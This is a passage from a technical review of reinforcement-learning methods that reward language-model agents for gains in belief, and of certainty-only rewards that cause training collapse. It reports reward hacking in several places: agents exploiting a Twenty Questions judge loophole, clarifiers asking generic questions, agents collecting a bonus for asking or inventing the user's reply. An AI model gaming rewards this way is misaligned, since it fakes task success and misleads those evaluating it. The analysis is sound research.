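| GRPO | 16.5 | 45.7 | 24.4 | 59.1 |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8 | 53.1 | 33.7 | 64.0 |

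(Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the larger ΔBelief-RL agent are 35.7% and 66.1%.)

Repeated questions and game length also fell faster during training with ΔBelief-RL than with GRPO. It is less clear that the agents' beliefs changed as intended. The trained 4-billion-parameter agent's belief in the secret rose faster over a game than the starting model's. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent showed no visible difference from its starting model, although its success rate had more than doubled. It may have improved mainly by wasting fewer turns.

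Training collapsed when the weight λ was 0.5 or more, was stable at 0.05 and worked best at 0.1. The raw gains ranged from about −22 to 24 nats, so with λ = 0.5 a single question could earn up to 12, six times the reward for winning. Even with λ = 0.1 the maximum is 2.4, slightly more than the reward for winning, although such extreme gains are presumably rare.

The agents also learned to exploit a loophole. The judge ended the game as soon as a question contained the secret word, even as one example among several. One agent won by asking whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge this behavior and call it the optimal policy for that environment. The GRPO agents trained with the same judge, so the loophole alone does not explain why ΔBelief-RL beat them, though the ΔBelief-RL agents may have exploited it better. But the loophole makes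 the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, which won only 14.4% of its games, much less impressive, because that model had no training in which to discover it.

Tests on other tasks are more reassuring. In Guess My City, a program rejected turns that bundled several questions or named several candidate cities. The ΔBelief-RL agents still beat the GRPO agents by 3.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 12.6 points at 4 billion. In one game, where the city was Ujjain, India, the larger ΔBelief-RL agent asked about temples and pilgrimage and needed 9 questions, while the GRPO agent went through the Indian states one by one and needed 16. On a customer-service task that also forbade bundled questions, the ΔBelief-RL agents led by 5.1 points at the smaller size and 11.1 at the larger.

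The largest leads, 24.5 and 28.5 points, came from a murder mystery, but they are weaker evidence. There were only 50 cases, each with at most five suspects, and a case ended as soon as the agent accused the right one, so an agent with 20 steps could accuse each suspect in turn.

### Pass@k

Auzina and colleagues also checked whether their agents fell behind the starting models when both were given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues' mathematics models did. The ΔBelief-RL agents stayed ahead with up to 128 games per secret, so training had done more than make existing successes more frequent.

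That comparison leaves out GRPO, which raised pass@8 considerably with the outcome reward alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the belief reward. In single games, ΔBelief-RL leads GRPO by 8.3 points with the smaller model and 9.4 with the larger one. At k = 8, the leads are 7.4 and 4.9 points, so about half of the larger model's advantage disappears when both agents get eight tries. The remaining lead suggests that the belief reward helped the agent find some secrets that the GRPO agent missed in all eight games. This is the most direct evidence that a belief reward can raise pass@k, although nobody has published the comparison with GRPO at higher k.

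### Search agents

IGPO (information gain-based policy optimization), which Guoqing Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, rewards a search agent after each search by how much the probability it gives to the reference answer has risen. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reimplements IGPO as a starting point for its own method. This version scores an answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.74. The gain is the difference between the reference answer's scores before and after the search. Because this leaves out the logarithm that ΔBelief-RL uses, a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand brings almost no reward.

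Other groups' tests suggest that IGPO helps modestly. Zhang and colleagues found that IGPO averaged 36.3% on seven question-answering datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model. The published figures were 32.5% for Search-R1, which rewards only the outcome, and 37.0% for GiGPO, which credits individual steps without measuring beliefs. In a separate study of agents that search with both text and images, IGPO beat GRPO by about one point. Zhang and colleagues also found that IGPO's policy entropy fell quickly during training, which they took to mean the agent was settling too early on a narrow range of behaviour.

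Their method, IGRPO, uses the gain mainly to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. The attempts at a question form a tree. After each round of searches, the program draws five unfinished attempts to extend, choosing each with a probability proportional to

exp(γ · v)

where v is the average of the attempt's current answer score and its latest gain. Suppose two unfinished attempts have values of 0.8 and 0.1. With γ = 1, the program chooses the better one 67% of the time, and with γ = 5, 97% of the time. With γ = 0 it chooses at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of draws grows, the probability of sampling a complete attempt approaches the policy's own probability for it, multiplied by exp(γV) and rescaled, where V is the sum of the values along the way. The policy therefore trains on a sample with more promising searches than it would produce by itself.

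With the 3-billion-parameter model, IGRPO averaged 39.9% and random selection averaged 35.5%. Setting γ to 5 gave worse results than setting it to 1 on most of the datasets, probably because it left too few alternatives to explore. Each IGRPO training step took 20% longer than an IGPO step.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that information gain is more useful for choosing attempts than for rewarding them, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on this. Attempts that the program stops extending never reach an answer, so the program has to give them some other reward. In the best version, this reward is half the answer score for the first 150 training steps and the full score for the last 50. When Zhang and colleagues set that reward to zero, the average fell from 39.9% to 36.9%, about level with GiGPO and IGPO. Most of the improvement over those methods therefore depends on rewarding abandoned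 attempts for a high belief in the right answer.

### Correcting a teacher's preferences

Information gain can also correct the advice of a larger model. In on-policy distillation, a small student model makes its own attempts, and a larger teacher model scores every token the student writes:

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Training reinforces tokens that the teacher scores highly, but the teacher scores a search query before its results are known. In *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's score and the information gain had opposite signs for 43.7% of the queries over 300 attempts. In one attempt, the student searched in Japanese for free admission to the Towada Art Center and found the answer. The teacher penalised the query because the teacher would have worded it differently,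 although the teacher's own query found nothing useful.

Their method, IG-OPD, measures how much each result changes the log-probability the teacher assigns to the right answer. It multiplies this change by a weight and adds it to the score of the query that produced the result. It also gives more weight to turns where the probability changed a lot in either direction. On six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.4% for a 2-billion-parameter student and from 53.3% to 55.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one. On the benchmark where they tested the parts separately, the smaller student gained 6.3 points, but 2.6 of those came from giving every turn equal weight regardless of its length, which doesn't involve measuring belief.

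In the same experiments, when the first search raised the belief in the right answer, the final answer was right 87.5% of the time. When a later search raised it, the final answer was right only 54.3% of the time. Falls in belief were more informative late in an attempt, when 85.7% of them preceded a wrong answer. Li and colleagues think that small late changes are mostly noise. If so, rewarding every rise, however late and small, would reward a good deal of noise.

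They also found that the correction discouraged searching early in training. The student was so bad at searching then that most results lowered the belief in the right answer, so the correction penalised searching in general. With the correction at full strength from the start, the average attempt shrank from 6.06 turns to 5.29 within 40 training steps. Increasing its weight gradually kept the average at 5.78. Auzina and colleagues' clipping would also remove this penalty, but it lets an agent gain reward when the belief falls and then recovers.

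### InfoReasoner's theory and its reward

Hu and colleagues built a method called InfoReasoner on a theory about entropy, but they train it with a different quantity. Besides the results described earlier on expected and total falls in entropy, they prove that a more informative source brings at least as large an expected fall. The reward in training is

r = log p(right answer | evidence) − log p(right answer | no evidence)

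Hu and colleagues changed the reward to avoid rewarding confident mistakes. They present the new reward as a fall in another measure of uncertainty, −log p(right answer), but this measure doesn't meet their theory's conditions. The theory requires a measure to be concave and to equal zero whenever the agent is certain. This one is convex, and it is infinite when the agent is certain of a wrong answer. Their proofs therefore do not carry over to the new reward.

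A related guarantee does hold for a well-calibrated agent, whose expected gain in log-belief in the right answer equals its expected fall in entropy. In the earlier example of the refuted favourite, the refuting result had a 14% chance and raised the belief in the second answer from 0.10 to 0.50. If the second answer is right, the chance of that result is 0.50 × 0.14 / 0.10, or 70%. The average gain in log-belief in that answer is then 0.70 × 1.61 − 0.30 × 1.05, or about 0.81 nats. Averaging the gains for all four possible right answers, weighted by the agent's beliefs, gives 0.16 nats, which equals the expected fall in entropy.

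This is a general identity in information theory, so the two rewards agree on average over many questions when the agent is calibrated. They differ when the agent is overconfident, and a reward tied to the right answer is most useful in that case.

InfoReasoner also gives less detailed credit than its description suggests. Hu and colleagues say that the reward provides dense credit for each retrieval step, but the formula combines everything into one number per attempt:

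R = (1 if the answer is exactly right, otherwise 0) + λ · (average r over the searches)

GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. A failed attempt that found useful evidence can therefore get a different reward from one that found none, but good and bad searches within the same attempt get the same credit. Because the formula takes an average, a necessary first search that reveals little about the answer lowers the reward.

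With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven datasets was 29.9% without the extra reward and 34.6% with the reward's weight, λ, set to 0.6. For weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, it was 32.7, 31.5, 30.4 and 32.0%. Every positive weight beat zero, which is good evidence that the reward helps. But accuracy varies so irregularly with the weight that chance differences between training runs could easily account for a few points. The 4.7-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because 0.6 was the best of five weights on these same datasets.

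### Questions to the user

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. Deng, Li and colleagues studied this in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026), using τ-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, which can ask the user a question after each tool call. The clarifier's reward is the change in the average log-probability per token of the user's true goal from before the question to after the reply. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that makes the true goal less probable earns a negative reward.

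If the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the clarifier tends to exploit this by asking generic questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulator, which gives details only in reply to specific and relevant questions.

With an 8-billion-parameter agent, the average success rate over the two domains was 15.4% without a clarifier and 14.9% with an untrained one, which asked 4.2 questions per task. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task and raised success to 17.8%. Telling the agent the user's full goal at the start gave 18.0%, so better questions could hardly have helped this agent further. Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7 points across five agents, but their figures for the individual agents average 3.4.

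When they rewarded only the log-probability after the reply, without subtracting the one before the question, success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling, because all the candidate questions in a group start from the same conversation. The value before the question is therefore the same for all of them, and the algorithm already removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The difference may come from how each version scored silence, or from chance.

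Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, published in September, separate the decision to ask from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, handles questions such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table that has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The agent should ask which year the user means. For each clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model computes

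gain = log p(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(right answer | conversation without the reply)

The program removes only the user's reply and keeps the agent's question in both versions, so the agent cannot earn the reward by putting a helpful hint into its question. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3.

A separate bonus teaches the agent when to ask for clarification, using labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear. When a question is ambiguous, the agent earns 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. When a question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and earns no bonus for answering directly.

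The two rewards divide the work partly because of how the algorithm normalises them. It compares the gain from each clarifying question only with the gains from other clarifying questions in the group, so an average one gets an advantage of zero. The gain can therefore teach the agent how to ask, but it says little about whether to ask. Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, fit this account:

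| Training | F1, all questions | F1 after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain scored by the current model | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The agent still asks for clarification too often. Only 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so at these rates about 60% of its requests respond to clear questions.

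Li and colleagues report several kinds of failed request. Some agents wrote a clarifying question and then made up the user's reply. Others restated the original question without asking anything. Removing the bonus roughly doubled the share of failed requests. With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the gain left the agent asking about as often as before, but its F1 after asking fell to near zero. It had apparently learned to collect the bonus for asking without getting anything useful from the reply.

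### Asking the user or checking the world

An agent has to ask the user for some missing information, such as what an airline passenger means by a "later" flight, but it can look up facts about the world, such as the ticket number, itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps from τ-Bench and found that 89.1% of the cases of missing information concerned the world and 10.9% the user. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that an agent that knew the user's full goal still failed most of its tasks.

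Their system, PROUR, samples several interpretations of what the user wants. For each one, it estimates a probability distribution over the agent's next action. The entropy of the average distribution splits into two parts:

total entropy = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within an interpretation

Suppose there are two interpretations and two possible actions. If each interpretation makes a different action certain, the total entropy is 0.69 nats and all of it is disagreement, so the agent should ask the user. If both interpretations leave the two actions equally likely, the total is again 0.69 nats, but none of it is disagreement. Knowing what the user meant would not help the agent choose an action, so it should check the world. PROUR asks the user whenever disagreement exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it checks the world if the average entropy is high, and acts if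 it is not. It deals with disagreement first because which facts are worth checking may depend on what the user wants.

A small model then writes the question. When it asks the user, its reward is the increase in the log-probability of the user's true goal, and when it checks the world, its reward is the increase in the log-probability of the next action in a reference solution. PROUR reached an average success rate of 28.2% on τ-Bench, 4.6 points higher than the strongest earlier method, with about two fewer steps per task.

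### What a frozen scorer prevents

ΔBelief-RL, IGPO, Deng and colleagues' clarifier and PROUR all measure belief with the model they are training. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy, and IG-OPD uses a frozen teacher. A model that scores itself during training can increase its measured gain without finding out more. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.6 with it. The gain is 1.10 nats. If training lowers the first probability to 0.05, the gain rises to 2.48 nats, although the question and the reply are the same. With a frozen scorer, the same text always gets the same score, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing the text.

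In the most direct test, reported in the last row of the CIGAsk table, Li and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the current model as the scorer. F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, below the 0.683 that the agent reached with neither extra reward. This does not quite show that the agent learned to inflate its gains. If it had, its reward should have kept rising, but the average rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen copy. The agent may simply have learned poorly from an unstable signal. Each result also comes from a single training run.

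Other experiments show that freezing the scorer is not always necessary. In Deng and colleagues' training, the model's belief before the question fluctuated without a clear trend, while its belief after the reply rose, so the clarifier was earning its reward in the intended way. Xie and colleagues got their best results when they refreshed the scorer from time to time, which also counts against freezing it permanently. Auzina and colleagues tried a scorer that lagged behind the policy, and it did worse than their clipped reward. However, the large negative gains they report for that version suggest that it had no clipping, so the comparison is weak evidence about the scorer.

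Freezing the scorer also does not protect against weaknesses elsewhere. It would not have closed the loophole in Twenty Questions or made the over-helpful simulated user stricter. A frozen scorer can also become outdated, because a reply that would have been informative to the original model may be redundant for the trained one.

### One right answer

All these methods need a known target during training, such as a reference answer, a secret word or the user's true goal. CIGAsk also needs labels for ambiguity. None of this is needed after training, but the requirement limits training to tasks where someone has already written down the solution. Deng and colleagues add that their user goals come from a controlled environment, and that real users may give incomplete or ambiguous replies.

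The reference answer can also be just one of several valid answers. Suppose a task has two valid solutions, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.4. It then finds good evidence for the one that is not the reference, whose probability rises to 0.9 while the reference's falls to 0.05. The gain is log(0.05 / 0.4), or −2.1 nats, so an unclipped reward penalises a search that led to a valid solution. PROUR has the same problem with its reference action, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this action may not be the only valid one. Hu and colleagues group replies by meaning, which helps with different wordings of one solution but not with different solutions. Xie and colleagues add up the probabilities of all accepted answers, which helps only if someone has listed those answers.

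Auzina and colleagues' experiments could not show whether this makes an agent's outputs less diverse. Each game of Twenty Questions has one secret, so a higher pass@k means the agent found more routes to a single right answer. Tasks with several good solutions, such as repairing a program or planning a trip, would test whether the agent still proposes different ones, but none of these groups measured pass@k on such a task.

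## What happens when certainty is the only reward

The belief rewards in Twenty Questions and web search worked only because someone had written down the right answer. In the spring of 2025, several groups trained language models without giving them the right answers, and rewarded them only for being certain or for agreeing with themselves. Accuracy rose at first, often by about as much as in training with right answers, but in longer runs it usually fell again. In nearly all of these experiments, a model reads a mathematics or programming problem and writes one solution without using tools, so the results apply only indirectly to agents. They do show what an uncertainty reward does without an outcome reward.

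### Rewards without answers

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Each attempt's reward is the fraction of all attempts that fall in its group. If five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, each 12 earns 0.625, each 15 earns 0.25 and the 9 earns 0.125. The program skips questions on which the model is already nearly certain or almost completely unsure. TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in the same month, uses a majority vote instead, so each 12 would earn 1 and the other answers would earn nothing.

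Other methods use the token probabilities. EM-RL (Shivam Agarwal and colleagues) and RENT (Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues) reward low average entropy. A second version of EM-RL rewards a high average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty", a measure of how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used no reward and adjusted the model directly to reduce its average entropy.

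For an output of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the quantities are:

| Method | What training increases |
|---|---|
| EMPO | Share of attempts with the same answer |
| TTRL | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 |
| RENT, EM-RL (token version), one-shot minimisation | −(1/n) Σ Hₜ |
| EM-RL (trajectory version) | (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ) |
| Intuitor | −(1/nV) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j)) |

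When a model is already sure of its next token, self-certainty can still rise a lot while entropy barely falls. With a vocabulary of four tokens and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08 nats. If the likely token rises to 0.997 and the others fall to 0.001 each, self-certainty rises to 3.80, while entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.02. Unlike entropy, which cannot go below zero, self-certainty has no limit in the direction being rewarded, so a model can always increase its reward by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

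The early results were impressive. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Method and model | Test | Before | After | Trained with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| One-shot minimisation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six benchmarks | 29.2 | 51.1 | 47.7 |

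(The last comparison is with a model that another group trained for 1,000 steps on a single problem with its answer. Gao and colleagues also used a single problem, for 10 steps.)

Training with Intuitor on mathematics alone also improved the model's programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the GRPO model trained with right answers scored 8.5%.

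### Where the early gains come from

A model can be capable of solving a problem and still score zero because it rambles or puts its answer where the marking program does not check. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%. Rewarding the model's confidence probably taught it to write proper answers rather than to do arithmetic.

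EMPO's results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, support the same conclusion. EMPO raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score from 6.8% to 34.1%, but the base model scored 35.3% when its prompt included five worked examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the examples raised the score from 32.1% to 46.8%, and EMPO raised it to 50.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore available without further training. Zhang and colleagues also found that EMPO's advantage over the base model in pass@k shrank as k grew, and that the base model sometimes overtook it. They concluded that training had made the model better at selecting reasoning it could already produce.

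The one-shot result calls for more caution. Accuracy peaked around step 10 and then declined, although entropy kept falling. Average scores differed by up to a factor of two between runs that differed only in random seed, and Gao and colleagues reported peak performance. The same training barely changed the score of Llama 3.1 8B (from 32.0% to 33.1%) and lowered the score of a model already trained with reinforcement learning (from 49.3% to 44.5%).

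They also needed labelled answers to choose their training problem, because they looked for problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. In their example, the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds of pressure on a sail. The recorded answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct figure is 12.7, so a model that solved it correctly could have been marked wrong.

### The majority-vote update

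In March 2026, He and colleagues argued that all these rewards work by sharpening, which makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, whether or not they are correct. The argument is clearest for rewards based on a majority vote.

Let p(y) be the current probability of an output y, and q(y) its probability after an update. Suppose the update maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

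Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Outputs that agree with the majority have r = 1, so the update multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. The others have r = 0 and get a factor of 1. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, its new probability is

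p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is easier to follow in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), because each update multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. One full update raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 0.64, and a second raises them to 4.93, or 0.83. Two more take the probability to 0.93 and 0.97. A wrong answer that wins the vote gains just as quickly, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

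This eliminates diversity across attempts. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.30. One update lowers that probability to 0.18, and a second lowers it to 0.08. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right falls from 0.94 to 0.79 and then 0.51, and it approaches zero if training continues.

### What the theorem assumes

In real training, each update moves only part of the way to its optimum. He et al. prove that the probability p of the majority answer still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Eventually, each update multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − p, by at most a roughly constant factor below 1. If every update reaches its optimum, that factor is e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β = 1.

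A test of rewarding only certainty used four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start remained so throughout, growing from between 7% and 15% of the attempts to more than 98% after 50 steps.

Ordinary training uses far fewer attempts, so the first assumption is less likely to hold. If a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.55 and another with 0.45, the less likely answer wins a majority vote over seven attempts 39% of the time. A few such votes early in training could put that answer permanently ahead, whether it is right or wrong. The theorem is therefore more reliable when the model clearly favours one answer than when the probabilities are close.

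The derivation also measures the penalty from the current policy, which changes after every update. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, then with β = 1 the probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and stop there. A strong enough fixed penalty could therefore prevent collapse. But when He and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, which they attribute to a conflict between the penalty and the reward. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty was too weak, because a β of 0.005 allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰ before the penalty stops them.

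### From votes to entropy

He et al. extend the argument to other certainty rewards with a proof sketch. It relies on a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that outputs the model assigns higher probability also receive higher rewards. Training then makes the more likely output even more likely, which preserves or widens its lead in reward. The sketch also assumes that a gradient update never reverses this. They exclude self-certainty because it lacks the property, though they expect it to sharpen the model too.

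The property holds if the reward is the probability of the whole output, as in RLSC, another 2025 method. It does not hold in general for rewards averaged over tokens, which He and colleagues include in their claim, so their proof has a gap. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.30. If the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average rises to −0.155. The longer text gets a higher reward, even though it is less probable as a whole because each extra token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. A model can exploit averaged entropy in the same way, as the earlier example of predictable filler showed.

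Multiplying the probabilities creates the opposite incentive. The 200-token solution has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. A 10-token answer with the same average has a probability of e⁻³, or 0.05. GRPO's normalisation makes this worse. If one of eight attempts is much shorter than the others, its reward is far larger than theirs, so it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38, regardless of which attempts are correct.

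He and colleagues observed both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards. Both average-based EM-RL rewards led to repetition, and the multiplied-probability reward led to very short answers. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the training data. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so a model cannot raise its reward by padding its reasoning.

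### Rise and fall

The main experiments used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

He and colleagues varied the temperature (how randomly the model samples its tokens), the number of attempts, the size of each update's batch and the KL penalty. More attempts make a vote more reliable, but they made the model collapse sooner, within 220 steps with 16 attempts and within 180 with 32. Updating the model on one attempt or question at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, though this setting makes up to 64 updates per step, so those 20 steps may contain more updates than most full runs. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps,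 or four passes through the data.

To see the effect on individual questions, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model surer but did not change whether its most likely answer was right. In the other three, the answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

These results fit the sharpening argument, but the theorem does not explain the collapse. If training only strengthened the majority answer to each question, accuracy would rise to the original model's majority-vote accuracy and stay there, but the collapsed models did much worse. He and colleagues track "reward accuracy", the share of attempts that get the same reward from majority voting as they would from correct marking. When all attempts at each question agree, this is the share of questions the model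 gets right. In a full collapse it falls below 1%, so the model is nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong, including on questions it used to get right. A model could reach that state by, for example, giving the same answer to every question.

Accuracy can also rise above the supposed limit. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without the correct answers, and then tested it on the same problems. It got 68.1% right on average, while the original model's majority vote over 1,024 answers got 50.8%. He and colleagues conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems. Showing this would require comparing the two models' pass@k, since the original model may already have solved the extra problems occasionally.

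Part of the explanation is probably that all questions share the same model, so an update for one question also changes the answers to others. He et al. trained separately on six problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, and the answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. These two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. Still, the experiment shows that training on wrong answers can correct answers to other problems. Over thousands of questions, the same spillover could presumably also cause the damage.

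### Small training sets

The collapse did not happen when the training set was small enough. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did.

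A suggested explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. This supports the explanation, although a twofold difference seems small next to the difference in outcome.

In a harder test, they chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet scores on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions improved. This improvement cannot have come from learning correct solutions to the training problems. It seems more likely to have come from better habits, such as stating a final answer clearly. He and colleagues cite Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues, who likewise attribute early gains to learning the output format, and who attribute later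 losses to suppressing uncertain transitional words that help the model reason.

Small datasets suit test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and found that accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. Test-time training is the best practical argument for using certainty as the only reward. But the model learns mainly to commit to answers it already tends to give, so its confident mistakes will usually remain.

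### Using the collapse as a measurement

Some models avoid collapse for much longer than others. Under majority voting, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while a model of the same size trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, stayed above 0.8 throughout.

He et al. turned this into a test of how well a model will learn from right answers. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the collapse step predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, testing all seven models used 5.6 times fewer tokens than fully training them.

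The seven collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Because they fall into two clusters, the correlation may mostly reflect one difference between two groups of models. The test would be more convincing if it could rank models within a cluster.

He and colleagues also say that the test needs no right answers, but this is true only of the training. Reward accuracy compares the majority-vote reward with the true one, so someone needs the answers to see when it drops below 1%. A version without labels would have to detect the collapse from another sign, such as all attempts beginning to agree.

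### Results on code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried certainty rewards on programming, where voting is awkward because two correct programs can look completely different. They used 6,753 problems to train the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The four rewards were self-certainty, average entropy, average log-probability, and the average gap between the two most likely tokens.

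Accuracy on LiveCodeBench again rose early and then fell. With the entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO with real test cases reached at step 100. With the self-certainty reward, it had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. When the models could write longer answers, GRPO reached 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best certainty reward.

All four rewards shortened the answers, from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that averaging over tokens encourages padding, but the two models initially wrote answers of different lengths. A base model that writes little can lower its average uncertainty by adding repetition, whereas a model that writes thousands of tokens of uncertain reasoning before a fairly predictable program can lower it by leaving out the reasoning. In an invented example,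 7,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.5 nats per token and 300 tokens of code at 0.1 average 0.48, while the code alone averages 0.1. Averaging therefore removes the automatic advantage of short texts, but it can still reward a model for dropping useful reasoning.

The early gains may come partly from the same shortening. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and many of the original ones probably reached that limit before the program was finished.

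The two studies also differ on self-certainty. He et al. found it among the most stable rewards, and in some of their tests the model neither collapsed nor improved much. Jin et al. found that it declined most. Zhao et al. reported that Intuitor's scores separated right from wrong answers better than those of a GRPO model. On code, however, the separation was worse after training with self-certainty, because wrong answers became more certain too. Zhao et al. trained on mathematics and for a short time, so their result may describe the rising part of the curve.

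The task and the reward must affect when a model collapses, as well as its initial knowledge, because the model that was very stable under majority voting in mathematics collapsed within about 100 steps on code. This counts against a stronger claim by He and colleagues, that initial knowledge, and not engineering choices, determines when collapse occurs.

Test-time training was less safe on code. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of one LiveCodeBench version, and answers became very short around step 70. Accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty but held at about 14% with the entropy reward. These results do not strictly conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found training on 128 problems safe and training on 512 unsafe, because 279 lies between the two.

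Jin and colleagues also tested certainty rewards as a warm-up for GRPO. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 of GRPO, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with GRPO alone. After 105 steps of self-certainty and the same 40 of GRPO, it scored only 12.0%. The drop was smaller with the entropy reward, from 15.1% to 14.8%. A short warm-up might save some test cases, but showing this would require a comparison with 40 steps of GRPO from scratch.

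### What pretraining contributes

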